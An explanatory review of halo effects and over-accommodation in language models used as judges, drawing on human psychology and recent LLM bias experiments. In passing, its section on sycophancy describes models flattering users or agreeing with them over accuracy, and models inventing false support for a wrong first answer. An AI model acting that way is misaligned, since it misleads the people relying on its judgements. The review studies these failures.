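# Halo effects and uncritical acceptance of persuasive accounts in language model judgements

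## What a halo effect is, and how language models come to judge

A halo effect is an error of judgement in which a favourable impression of a person or thing, or of one of its attributes, leads someone to rate another attribute more highly, even though the impression is not evidence for it. For example, a teacher might give an essay more marks for its argument because the handwriting is neat. Psychologists have studied halo effects in human raters for more than a century. In the last few years, people have also started using language models to make many judgements. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. Employers use them to rate job applicants, teachers to grade answers, AI developers to score the output of other models, and individuals to decide who is right in a quarrel. Researchers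 have begun to test these models for halo effects, largely with methods from psychology.

A model can also accept a persuasive argument, explanation or story beyond what the evidence supports. This error has no settled name. Researchers call it persuasion bias, plausibility capture, deference or narrative overfitting, depending on what they tested, and over-accommodation is a descriptive label that covers them all. As in the halo effect, something that should not count, such as a fluent explanation or a pleasant manner, changes the model's judgement of something else. Both errors are hard to prove because fluency and pleasantness are sometimes evidence.

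### Ratings that agree too well

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect, although Frederick Wells had noticed something similar in 1907. Thorndike studied ratings made under an army plan, devised by Walter Dill Scott, in which a superior rated each man for physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character. Superiors were told to estimate each quality independently of the others. Thorndike (1920) took one flight commander's ratings of 137 aviation cadets and calculated the correlations between them. The commander was, by Thorndike's account, a very conscientious officer. A correlation of 0 means that one rating doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect step. The commander's ratings of intelligence correlated at .51 with physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character.

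Thorndike found such correlations "too high and too even". They were too high because nobody expects a man's build to predict his intelligence that well. They were too even because intelligence surely has more to do with leadership than with physique, yet the two correlations are close. The average correlations for three other raters were lower but similarly even (.31 between physique and intelligence, .39 between physique and leadership, .28 between physique and character). *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook that retells the study, also reports an average correlation of .67 between general ability for officer work and flying ability, though one would expect such a specialised skill to be somewhat independent of general ability.

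But Thorndike had no independent measure of the cadets' intelligence or character. His argument depends on a guess about how strongly these qualities are correlated, and the real correlation may be higher than he supposed. The psychologist William Cooper introduced the usual terms for this problem in 1981. True halo is the actual correlation between the attributes, and illusory halo is the extra correlation that the rater adds.

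An invented example with four cadets shows how the addition can arise. The rater forms a general impression of each man, equal to the average of his two true scores, then moves both ratings halfway towards that impression.

| Cadet | True intelligence | True physique | General impression | Rated intelligence | Rated physique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
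| C | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The true scores correlate at 0.40 and the ratings at 0.81, so the rater has roughly doubled the correlation between the two qualities. The average on each quality is 5 before and after, so a check for excessive generosity would not detect the error. Someone who saw only the last two columns could not tell this rater from a perfectly accurate one whose four cadets really had those scores.

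True halo also justifies some inferences from one attribute to another. If intelligence and physique correlate at 0.40, and a rater knows only that a cadet's intelligence is two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above average, the best simple guess is that his physique is 0.8 standard deviations above average. The inference becomes an error when the rater has properly examined the cadet's physique and still lets his intelligence influence the physique rating.

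Two judgements can correlate even when neither influences the other, as Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect*. They imagine a football player who likes hearty manners and thinks brawn handsome, and a drama student who likes wit and thinks lean men handsome. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each student's ratings of likability will correlate with their ratings of looks, even though each student judges the two separately.

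Research on human raters suggests that true halo is hard to measure and subtract from the halo in their ratings. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* reports an experiment in which people watched sets of videotapes that varied widely in true halo. Only extreme differences in true halo led to reliable differences in the correlations between ratings. Solomonson and Lance (1997) found no relationship in either direction between true halo and the influence of raters' general impressions. The review *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* proposed a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, partly because true and illusory halo had not been separated. The same caution applies when a language model gives an essay similar marks on five criteria, because the essay may be similarly good on all five.

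### One teacher in two manners

An experimenter can avoid this difficulty by changing the general impression while keeping the attributes the same. Nisbett and Wilson filmed a Belgian psychology instructor, a native French speaker with a fairly strong accent in English, answering the same questions in two interviews of about seven minutes each. In the warm version, he welcomed discussion and set papers that students seemed to enjoy. In the cold version, he allowed little discussion and gave weekly multiple-choice quizzes, saying that students couldn't otherwise be trusted to do the reading. Half of 118 University of Michigan students saw the warm interview and half saw the cold one. They then rated how much they would like him as a teacher, on an eight-point scale, and how appealing or irritating they found his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent.

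Students liked the same teacher much more in the warm interview than in the cold one, with mean ratings of 5.48 and 3.18. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but an overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating.

He may have smiled more when he was being warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to 34 other students. These students' ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the versions, so the difference must have come from the soundtrack. The silent films could not show whether his accent changed, so they had to assume that he spoke the same way both times.

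The students did not notice that their liking for the teacher had affected their other ratings. When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether it had, most said no. Another 56 were asked the reverse, whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold teacher said that all three had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made them rate all three lower. Most students kept to their denials when questioned afterwards, some heatedly.

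Nisbett and Wilson explain this by arguing that people have little access to the processes that produce their judgements. A student who dislikes the teacher finds the accent irritating without noticing that the irritation comes from the dislike. They add that a halo effect probably depends on this ignorance, because people who could judge the accent independently would surely do so. One experiment cannot establish such a general thesis, but even without it, a rater's own report is poor evidence of whether a halo effect occurred. Researchers who study language models have the same reason to compare the models' scores and put little weight on the explanation a model writes for its score.

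### Jurors and stories

Research on juries describes a human counterpart of over-accommodation. Trial evidence arrives witness by witness, out of order and with gaps. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) proposed that jurors organize this evidence into a story of triggering events, goals, actions and consequences, then choose the verdict that fits the story best. Under this theory, which they call the story model, jurors decide from their own summary of the evidence rather than from the testimony itself. They accept the story that is most coherent, meaning complete, free of contradictions and plausible given what they know about the world. They are less confident if a rival story is equally coherent.

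Some of the evidence comes from a memory experiment that OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) retells. People read 119 statements from the real trial of a man named Johnson, who had killed a man named Caldwell, then gave a verdict and took an unexpected memory test. Those who had voted guilty remembered more of the statements from the prosecution's story. They also claimed to remember statements that had never been in the evidence and were only inferences from that story. Those who had voted not guilty made the same mistake in favour of the defence. Pennington and Hastie saw that this kind of result doesn't show whether the story led to the verdict, since jurors might decide first and construct a story afterwards to justify themselves.

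They therefore varied how easily jurors could form a story. They had 130 college students listen as mock jurors to a taped summary of the Johnson case, with 50 sentences of prosecution evidence followed by 50 of defence evidence, and then choose a verdict of murder or not guilty. Each side's evidence came either in story order (the order in which the events had happened) or in witness order (the order in which witnesses had given it at the original trial), which made four groups. The share voting guilty was 78% when the prosecution had story order and the defence had witness order, and 31% when this was reversed. It was 59% when both sides had story order and 63% when both had witness order.

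Every group heard the same facts, yet conviction rates differed by 47 percentage points between the extremes. The students also rated a side's case as stronger when it was presented in story order. They heard only a short tape and did not deliberate together, so the figures are not estimates for real juries. Hastie and Pennington add in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that their materials left out cases that stir up prejudice or strong emotion. Later work partly fits the pattern. In *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, Hastie (1999) mentions an unpublished experiment in which mock jurors convicted 75% of the time if the opening statement had prepared them for the prosecution's story and 40% if it had prepared them for the defence's. But a weak defence story did no better than none. Conviction rates were 48–54% with it and 42–45% without, and the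 difference was not statistically reliable.

Preferring a coherent story can be reasonable, since hearing events in sequence may help a juror understand them and a true account should be coherent. But false accounts can be coherent too, and Hastie and Pennington conclude that jurors, compared with an ideal judge of evidence, give too little weight to the credibility of the sources and the strength of the inferences drawn from the evidence. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, describes legal reasoning as running in both directions, so that the facts shape the verdict while the emerging verdict changes how the facts look, until they seem to support it more than they do. Something similar happened with the Belgian's accent.

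### How a language model judges

To have a language model judge something, a person writes a prompt with the item, the criteria and instructions for the format of the reply. The model generates text, and a program or a reader takes the verdict from it. A model used this way is called a judge model. The practice spread after 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This agreement is some reassurance that judge models are competent in ordinary ways, but not that they avoid errors people also make, such as the halo effect.

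The model usually gives its verdict as a score, a pairwise choice, or a decision to accept or reject. A score is a number, perhaps from 1 to 10, for the item as a whole or for each of several criteria. Scores can show small shifts if the model uses enough of the scale. If it gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8, some researchers average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, to detect changes of less than a point.

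In a pairwise choice, the model compares two items and picks the better one. This works well when the items are similar in quality, but if one is plainly better, an irrelevant detail may influence the model without changing its choice. Models can also favour an item because it comes first or second, so a careful experimenter runs each pair in both orders.

An accept or reject verdict answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a claim follows from a set of reports. The natural measure of over-accommodation is the correct rejection rate, the share of wrong answers that the model rejects. A model that rejected everything would score 100%, so better studies also include right answers and use signal detection measures, which assess the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from its general readiness to accept.

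### Holding the item fixed

The basic test is the one that Nisbett and Wilson used, in a form that suits a program. The experimenter has the model judge an item as it stands, which is the control condition, then adds or changes a single cue, such as a photograph or a phrase, and has the model judge it again. The quantity of interest is the shift:

shift = score with the cue − score without it

If the cue is irrelevant to the attribute being rated, the average shift in ratings over many items should be zero. The model shows a halo effect when an irrelevant favourable cue raises the average rating. Sometimes such a cue lowers it instead, which is called a reverse halo.

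A control condition can change how a result is read. In 1974 David Landy and Harold Sigall had sixty male students grade an essay on a nine-point scale. When the essay was good, it averaged 6.7 with a photograph of an attractive woman as its supposed author, 5.9 with a photograph of an unattractive woman, and 6.6 with no photograph. Compared with the essay without a photograph, the unattractive photograph lowered the average by 0.7, while the attractive one raised it by only 0.1. Without that comparison, one might have concluded that beauty had raised the mark.

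Language models are convenient subjects for this test because a model can judge both versions in separate conversations and carry nothing over from one to the other. Nisbett and Wilson needed separate groups, because a student who had seen both interviews would have guessed the purpose. A model's replies vary from run to run under the usual settings, so experimenters repeat each comparison many times. If they also want to estimate how much of a cue's effect passes through an intermediate impression, such as the candidate seeming warmer, they use mediation analysis.

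A change in score shows a halo effect only if the cue is irrelevant to the quality being judged, and people can dispute whether it is. Spelling mistakes don't directly show that an essay's facts are wrong, but they are some evidence of haste, and hasty writers may get facts wrong. Adding a cue in words may also change the score just by making the text longer, so a good control condition sometimes contains a neutral sentence of the same length.

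This problem is more acute for over-accommodation, because an explanation may contain real reasons, and a judge can reasonably become more confident after reading them. Experimenters often try to avoid this by attaching explanations to answers they know are wrong. Even then, a model that cannot check the answer might reasonably treat a good explanation as a sign that the answer is right, since right answers do tend to have better explanations. The case for over-accommodation is strongest when the prompt contains everything the model needs to see the mistake.

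### Persuasion with no user to please

Over-accommodation is easy to confuse with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The two overlap when a user argues for a wrong answer and the model gives way, but either can occur alone. If a user writes "I think it's B" without giving a reason and the model switches to B, it is deferring to the user, since there was no argument to persuade it. Over-accommodation occurs without sycophancy when a model grades an anonymous essay for a teacher who has expressed no opinion about it, and passes a wrong answer because the prose is confident and the steps seem to follow.

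An experimenter can distinguish sycophancy from susceptibility to persuasive text by presenting the same argument, word for word, once as the user's own view and once as a stranger's. If the model gives way only to the user, the problem is sycophancy, but if it gives way equally to both, it is responding to the text itself. The distinction matters in practice because hiding the user's opinion from the model might fix sycophancy but would not help a grader that is swayed by confident prose.

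### Proposed causes

Nobody has established why language models make these errors. Most of the direct evidence for the existing hypotheses comes from settings other than judging.

The associations may already be present in the training text. People tend to write admiringly about attractive and well-spoken characters, and a model that learns to predict such text will learn that one kind of praise goes with another. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan studied word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words according to the words that appear near them. Vectors built from ordinary web text reproduced many human associations, including harmless ones (flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones) and racial and gender stereotypes. It is plausible, but still a conjecture, that such associations, learned from text, also raise a judge model's scores.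 Researchers could test this directly by changing the training text and measuring whether the halo effect shrinks.

Another possible cause is preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model towards the kind that people prefer. If those people like agreeable or plausible answers, the model will learn to be agreeable and plausible. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that, in such comparisons, an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Both people and the preference models that developers train to imitate them sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one. This is good evidence that preference training sometimes rewards plausibility over truth in a model's own answers, but it does not directly show that the same training makes a model too lenient towards other people's arguments.

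The last candidate explanation is the way models write. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and predicts each piece from the text so far, including its own output. A high mark for clarity, once written, could therefore make a high mark for accuracy more likely. In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a related effect with questions such as whether a given number is prime. Models that had started with a wrong yes or no went on to invent false support for it. When shown those false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so the models often had the knowledge to reject claims they had made after a wrong first answer. The models are old now, and the experiment did not involve ratings. The hypothesis also cannot explain a halo effect when a model replies with a single number and writes nothing before it. If a cue still shifts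 that number, it must be acting through the prompt.

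## Short written scenarios, from general bias tests to mock trials

A short written scenario is the easiest way to hold an item fixed and change one cue. Some researchers have generated thousands of scenarios from templates, while others have written a few by hand and run each one several times.

### Rating one attribute after reading about another

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 language models for 30 biases, including the halo effect. They wrote a pair of templates for each bias, and GPT-4o filled in the gaps to suit 200 management situations, such as a clinical operations manager deciding whether to go ahead with a drug trial. Five versions of each situation gave 1,000 pairs per bias.

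In the control condition of the halo test, the model reads about an asset and rates one of its attributes on a seven-point scale. The treatment condition uses the same text but adds a positive or negative description of a second attribute, which should be independent of the first. The model receives the two versions in separate calls and can reason freely before choosing a rating. In a random half of the tests, the options are listed in reverse order, because models tend to favour options in certain positions.

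Malberg and colleagues turn each pair of ratings into a score:

score = k × (control rating − treatment rating) / the larger of the two ratings

The factor k is +1 or −1. For the halo test, it has to make the score positive whenever the rating moves in the direction of the description, so it is −1 for a good description and +1 for a bad one. Suppose the asset is a delivery van, the model has to rate its reliability, and the added sentence is about its paintwork. If the model gives the van 4 without the sentence and 6 after reading that the paintwork is beautiful, the score is −1 × (4 − 6) / 6 = 0.33. Other invented ratings for the same van give quite different scores:

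| Paintwork | Control rating | Treatment rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful | 4 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Beautiful | 6 | 7 | 0.14 |
| Beautiful | 4 | 3 | −0.25 |
| Ugly | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Ugly | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

From a rating of 4, a two-point fall counts for more than a two-point rise, because the formula divides by the larger rating. Ratings that start high also leave little room for a good description to raise them. The published averages pool good and bad descriptions, so they do not show how much of the effect comes from favourable impressions raising other ratings and how much from unfavourable ones lowering them.

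All 20 models had positive average scores on the halo test:

| Average score | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.50 or more | WizardLM-2 8x22B (0.53), Phi-3.5 (0.52) |
| 0.40 to 0.49 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.46), Yi-Large (0.42), Llama 3.1 405B (0.40) |
| 0.30 to 0.39 | Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small (0.39 each), Claude 3 Haiku (0.38), GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 72B (0.37 each), WizardLM-2 7B (0.34), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.33 each), Mistral Large (0.31) |
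| 0.20 to 0.29 | Gemma 2 9B (0.27), Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.20) |
| Below 0.20 | Gemma 2 27B (0.15), Llama 3.2 1B (0.14) |

A baseline that picked options at random scored −0.02, close to the expected zero. The 20 models averaged 0.35, which made the halo effect the sixth largest of the 30 biases. The published average of 0.34 appears to include the random baseline. Model size made little difference. Four Llama models, ranging from 3 billion to 405 billion parameters, scored 0.39 or 0.40. The smallest Llama had the lowest score, but probably not because of good judgement, since it failed to choose an option in a third of the tests across the whole battery.

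These scores are good evidence that an added description moves the ratings, usually in its own direction. That shift is a mistake only if the two attributes are independent, and GPT-4o wrote the details of each item, so they may not be. If the van is second-hand, beautiful paintwork is some evidence of a careful owner, and so of a reliable engine. Part of the measured shift could then reflect true halo, the real correlation between attributes. Malberg and colleagues checked 300 items by hand and found flaws in only three, but that was ten items per bias, which is few for a test that depends so heavily on independence. The control condition also has no neutral sentence in place of the description, so some of the shift might come from the longer text.

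### A warning that made the ratings worse

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested whether telling a model to be careful helps, as it should if the model is merely careless. They used items from the 2024 battery with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, sampling 100 pairs for each bias. They measured accuracy as how often a model gave the same answer as it did without the biasing detail. They then added an instruction to think carefully, rely only on objective facts and consider all the options fairly.

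The instruction lowered average accuracy on the halo items from 57.9% to 44.6%. It raised accuracy by 7.0 percentage points for in-group bias and 6.6 for the framing effect (answering differently when the same facts are worded differently), so it did not simply confuse the models. Perhaps the models treated the description of the other attribute as one of the objective facts they were supposed to rely on, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. The instruction might also have made the ratings generally harsher or more generous, which would reduce agreement with the original answers even if the halo effect stayed the same. The experiment would need the same instruction in the control condition to rule this out.

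Later batteries do not straightforwardly update the 2024 scores for newer models. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, but not for the halo effect. Results for other biases suggest that the 2024 scores may not carry over to newer models. The framing effect averaged 0.41 in the 2024 battery, in the same direction as in people, whereas *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports a reliable framing effect in the opposite direction across seven models. The two batteries used different kinds of framing question, and the later one had only five questions per bias, so the change may come from the questions rather than the models.

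Recent models also differ greatly. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a confirmation-bias effect of 42 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol and no detectable effect in Claude Opus 5. An average over many models would be a poor guide to either, so finding out whether a current model shows a halo effect requires testing that model.

### Prestige in court

Unlike the large batteries, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) used a handful of vignettes and ran each one repeatedly. Liu wanted to know whether language models might help judges to be fairer, and tested two versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Liu based the vignettes on earlier research and real cases, and changed names and other details to make the models less likely to repeat memorised answers.

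Three of the vignettes varied prestige. In an employment-discrimination case, the defendant was either an ordinary company or a prestigious one, and the model decided whether the company was guilty and how much compensation it should pay. In an embezzlement case, either a doctor or a receptionist had systematically stolen from patients, and the model gave a verdict and a sentence. In the third case, an expert witness from either Yale or Ohio State University testified about a defendant's mental state, and the model rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10.

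Liu ran every version in a fresh conversation until there were ten valid answers or 30 attempts. Refusals and answers without a number did not count as valid. The table gives the average damages in each condition and the differences for the other two cases. The last row gives Liu's human benchmarks, which come from earlier studies.

| | Damages, ordinary company | Damages, prestigious company | Ratio | Doctor's sentence minus receptionist's (years) | Death-sentence rating, Ohio State minus Yale |
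|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | $12.5M | $24.8M | 1.98 | +0.17 | +0.3 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | $13.9M | $21.8M | 1.57 | −0.05 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $11.9M | $25.1M | 2.11 | +1.07 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $8.5M | $17.2M | 2.02 | no valid answers | no valid answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $24.3M | $74.5M | 3.02 | −0.27 | +0.1 |
| People | | | 3.00 | +0.67 | +1.5 |

Every model awarded higher damages against the prestigious company. Liu reports ratios from 1.46 to 3.07 in the text but from 1.57 to 3.02 in the table. The average damages give a lowest ratio of 1.57, for ChatGPT 5 Thinking, and a highest of 3.07, for Gemini, so the table is right about the low end and the text is right about the high end. Liu concludes that the models showed about 25% less bias than people. The ratios in the table average 2.14, which is 29% below 3.

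Gemini's apparent match with people may depend on a single run. Its awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The largest must have been against the prestigious company, because awards against the ordinary company averaged $24.3 million, and ten awards with that average total only $243 million. If there were ten valid awards against the prestigious company, the other nine averaged about $47 million. That is 1.9 times the ordinary company's average, close to the ratios for most of the other models.

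### Is it a halo if the company pays more?

Liu counts the higher damages as a halo effect, but they hurt the prestigious company. A favourable halo would make a model less likely to conclude that a respected firm had discriminated, or more likely to excuse it. This would show most directly in the verdict, which Liu asked for, but the published results give only the damages. A model could be less likely to find against a famous firm and still award higher damages when it did.

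The simplest explanation for the larger awards is that prestigious companies tend to be rich, and a court may have to set a higher sum to deter a rich company. Their employees also tend to earn more, so they may lose more pay through discrimination. This explanation is more plausible because Liu adapted the vignette from a discrimination case against Goldman Sachs, which ended in a $215 million settlement. A model that awards more for these reasons may be making a fair inference from an incomplete description.

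Liu's experiment cannot distinguish a reverse halo from an inference about the companies' wealth. One could test this by giving both companies the same revenue, number of employees and salaries, and changing only their reputation. If the difference in damages disappeared, the models had been inferring wealth. If it remained, it might be a reverse halo.

The human benchmark has the same problem. Liu takes the ratio of 3 from research on employment-discrimination suits, where prestigious companies may also differ from others in size, pay and the number of people affected. The models read a single invented case in which only the company's prestige changed. A smaller ratio for the models does not show that they were fairer than jurors, who may have had better reasons to distinguish between the companies.

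### A thieving doctor and a witness from Yale

DeepSeek sentenced the doctor to almost 13 months more than the receptionist, while ChatGPT 5 Thinking and Gemini gave the doctor slightly less. The four models with valid answers averaged a difference of a little under three months, compared with eight months in the human study that Liu uses as a benchmark. Only DeepSeek exceeded the human figure, and the other three were far below it.

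As with the company, a longer sentence for the doctor would not be a favourable halo. A doctor who steals from patients arguably betrays a greater trust than a receptionist does. Someone who sentences the doctor more harshly for that reason is treating occupation as relevant to the crime, not letting a good impression affect an unrelated judgement. A crime unrelated to the defendant's work, such as dangerous driving on holiday, would make a cleaner test.

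The expert vignette has a more basic problem, because it is unclear which way a halo effect should move the rating. Liu describes the expert as testifying that the defendant was mentally fit to stand trial. If the Yale affiliation gives that testimony more weight, it should strengthen the case for going ahead with the trial, so the death-sentence rating should rise if it changes at all. Liu expects it to fall, reasoning that a convincing expert makes a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity more likely, which would make sense if the expert had said the defendant was insane. All four models with valid answers gave a lower rating with the Yale expert, but without a clear prediction it is hard to call this a halo effect.

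The differences of 0.1 to 0.6 points are also small compared with the variation between runs, since the ratings ranged from 3 to 9. Liu gives no standard errors, but if the standard deviation were 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference with ten runs in each condition would be about 0.67 points, larger than any difference observed. The differences may therefore be due to chance. For the same reason, the results for any single model don't establish that the effect is smaller than in people.

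More runs would reduce this uncertainty but would not show whether the result holds for a different crime or pair of universities. Each prestige comparison depends on one vignette, so ten answers to it are not ten independent tests of a prestige effect. The 1,000 halo items in the 2024 battery cover a wide range of situations, but people checked few of them.

Refusals also make the results less certain. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no valid answers in the embezzlement and expert cases, so the conclusions there cover only four models. If a model refused more often in one condition than in the other, the remaining answers may not be comparable, and their averages could differ even if prestige had no effect. Liu does not report refusal rates for each condition, so readers cannot check whether refusals were uneven.

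### Prestige that helps

Other experiments come closer to showing a favourable prestige halo. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a test in which a language model assessed business models. An extra sentence in the prompt identified the backer as the investor Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi, who served as the unknown name. Ratings were about 13 percentage points higher with either famous backer than with Kazemi, and the difference between Thiel and Musk was negligible.

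The unknown backer is a better control than no sentence at all, because all three prompts then contain an endorsement of about the same length. The favourable cue also raises the rating, as a halo effect requires. Whether the cue is irrelevant is debatable, since a successful investor's support might be weak evidence that a business model is sound, especially if the prompt says little else about it. But if the task is to assess the business model from its description, as in research that uses language models to code texts, the investor's name should not change the result.

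The evidence from software is mixed. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributed identical code to either a senior security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. The eight models' average susceptibility to this change was 18.4%, but some were more suspicious of the senior engineer's code, so prestige does not reliably help the person who has it.

### The virtuous victim

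Liu also tested the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to judge someone who has suffered harm as more moral than an otherwise identical person who has not. It is related to the halo effect, since sympathy for the victim may create a favourable impression that spreads to judgements of character.

In the milder vignette, a student called Lucia is studying with classmates when one of them, Ariana, borrows her iPad to look something up. Ariana returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. The models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales, and Liu combined the two ratings into one score.

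| Model | iPad returned | iPad broken | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 7.9 | 8.8 | +0.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 6.5 | 7.9 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7 | 7.4 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 8.0 | +1.9 |

All five models rated Lucia more favourably when her iPad broke. DeepSeek's rating rose by 0.5, matching the human benchmark, and the other four models' ratings rose by more. This is the most consistent result in Liu's experiments and the easiest to interpret as an error, because what Ariana does to the iPad is hardly evidence of Lucia's honesty. However, the broken iPad might make Lucia's generosity in lending it more noticeable, and so change what the model takes the story to be about. One could check this by giving Lucia a loss unrelated to any kind act, such as a storm damaging her bicycle.

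A second set of vignettes concerned sexual assault. Alicia meets Michael at a party. In one version nothing happens, in another he assaults her, and in a third she consents to intimacy, then wants to stop, and he forces her to continue. The human study Liu relies on found that earlier consent reduced the rise in a victim's moral rating by about a point. Liu reports no such reduction in the models.

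Little evidence supports that conclusion. DeepSeek and Gemini gave no valid ratings for the assault without earlier consent, and Claude gave none for either assault. Only the two ChatGPT models rated both, and both gave Alicia 9.0 each time. Because 9 is the top of the scale, these ratings might not show a slightly less favourable judgement of her when she had consented earlier. Liu's summary also reports a rise of 1.1 points for Gemini, but its ratings of 6.9 without an assault and 9.0 for the assault after earlier consent differ by 2.1.

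## Scoring a text on several criteria at once

A judge model can mark an essay for accuracy, clarity and style at once, much as the flight commander rated each cadet on several qualities. If its marks rise and fall together, the cause may again be a halo effect or a real correlation between the qualities, known as true halo.

### What a shared factor can mean

Suppose a judge model has marked a pile of essays on three criteria, and the marks have these invented correlations:

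| | Accuracy | Clarity | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Clarity | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Style | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a way of finding out whether a few unobserved quantities, or factors, could account for a table like this. The simplest version has one factor. It puts the marks for each criterion on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and treats each mark as a sum:

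mark = loading × factor + a part specific to the criterion

A criterion's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to the factor, the correlation between two criteria is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for accuracy, 0.8 for clarity and 0.7 for style fit the table exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The factor accounts for 81% of the variance in the accuracy marks (0.9 squared) and 49% of the variance in the style marks.

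The factor could be the real quality of the essays or the judge's general impression of them. Either would produce the same correlations and loadings, so this calculation can't show which it is.

The choice of texts also affects the correlations. Suppose that accuracy and style are unrelated among competent essays, and that the marks for each have a standard deviation of 1. If an equal number of very poor essays is added, with the same spread but an average four marks lower on both criteria, accuracy and style correlate at 0.8 over the whole set, even if the judge marks every essay perfectly.

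### Five criteria that rise and fall together

Judge models can produce much higher correlations than these. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Four judge models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B) compared other models' answers with a baseline answer from GPT-4. In a single reply, the judge said which answer was better for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Although the prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation (a correlation that uses only the order of the scores) above 0.93, averaged over the four judges.

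Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria. The correlations alone don't establish this, because the answers came from models as unequal as GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. An answer from OPT-125M is likely to be wrong, incomplete and badly written all at once, like the hopeless essays in the example.

The prompt also links the criteria by stating that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. It counts instructions about style and formatting as part of correctness. A judge that follows these definitions will give correlated scores.

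Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style each in isolation. The absolute scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models that had written the answers stayed largely the same. The change in scores suggests that the judges were not simply copying one score into the next. The ranking could have stayed stable because the better models were better on every criterion, or because the judge formed a general impression of each answer, which it reads in full even when scoring only one criterion.

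A simple halo effect doesn't explain the overall verdicts very well. If one general impression determined everything, the five scores should closely predict the overall verdict. They explained about 74% of the variance in GPT-4o mini's verdicts, but at most 13% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's when it did not reason first, and 29% when it did. Formatting problems may account for some of this gap, since about 13% of DeepSeek's verdicts in the main setting were unreadable and were recorded as "no preference". Some judges may also write plausible scores for each criterion and then choose the winner on other grounds.

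### Estimating the halo in essay marks

To separate halo from quality, a researcher needs an estimate of each text's quality that doesn't come from one judge alone. Educational researchers obtain this from many-facet Rasch models, which use the marks of all the raters to estimate the quality of each essay, the severity of each rater and the difficulty of each criterion together. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used this version:

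log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that the judge gives mark k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gives mark k−1. The higher mark is more likely for a better essay (higher θ) and less likely with a more severe judge (higher α) or a harder criterion (higher δ). The term ρ allows for differences between repeated markings, and τₖ is the difficulty of getting from mark k−1 to mark k.

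The fitted model predicts every mark, and the residual is the actual mark minus the prediction. If the model predicts 120 for one criterion and 100 for another, and the judge gives 160 for both, the residuals are +40 and +60. A judge's residuals correlate if they are usually positive together or negative together, and Sunkavalli measures halo as the average of these correlations.

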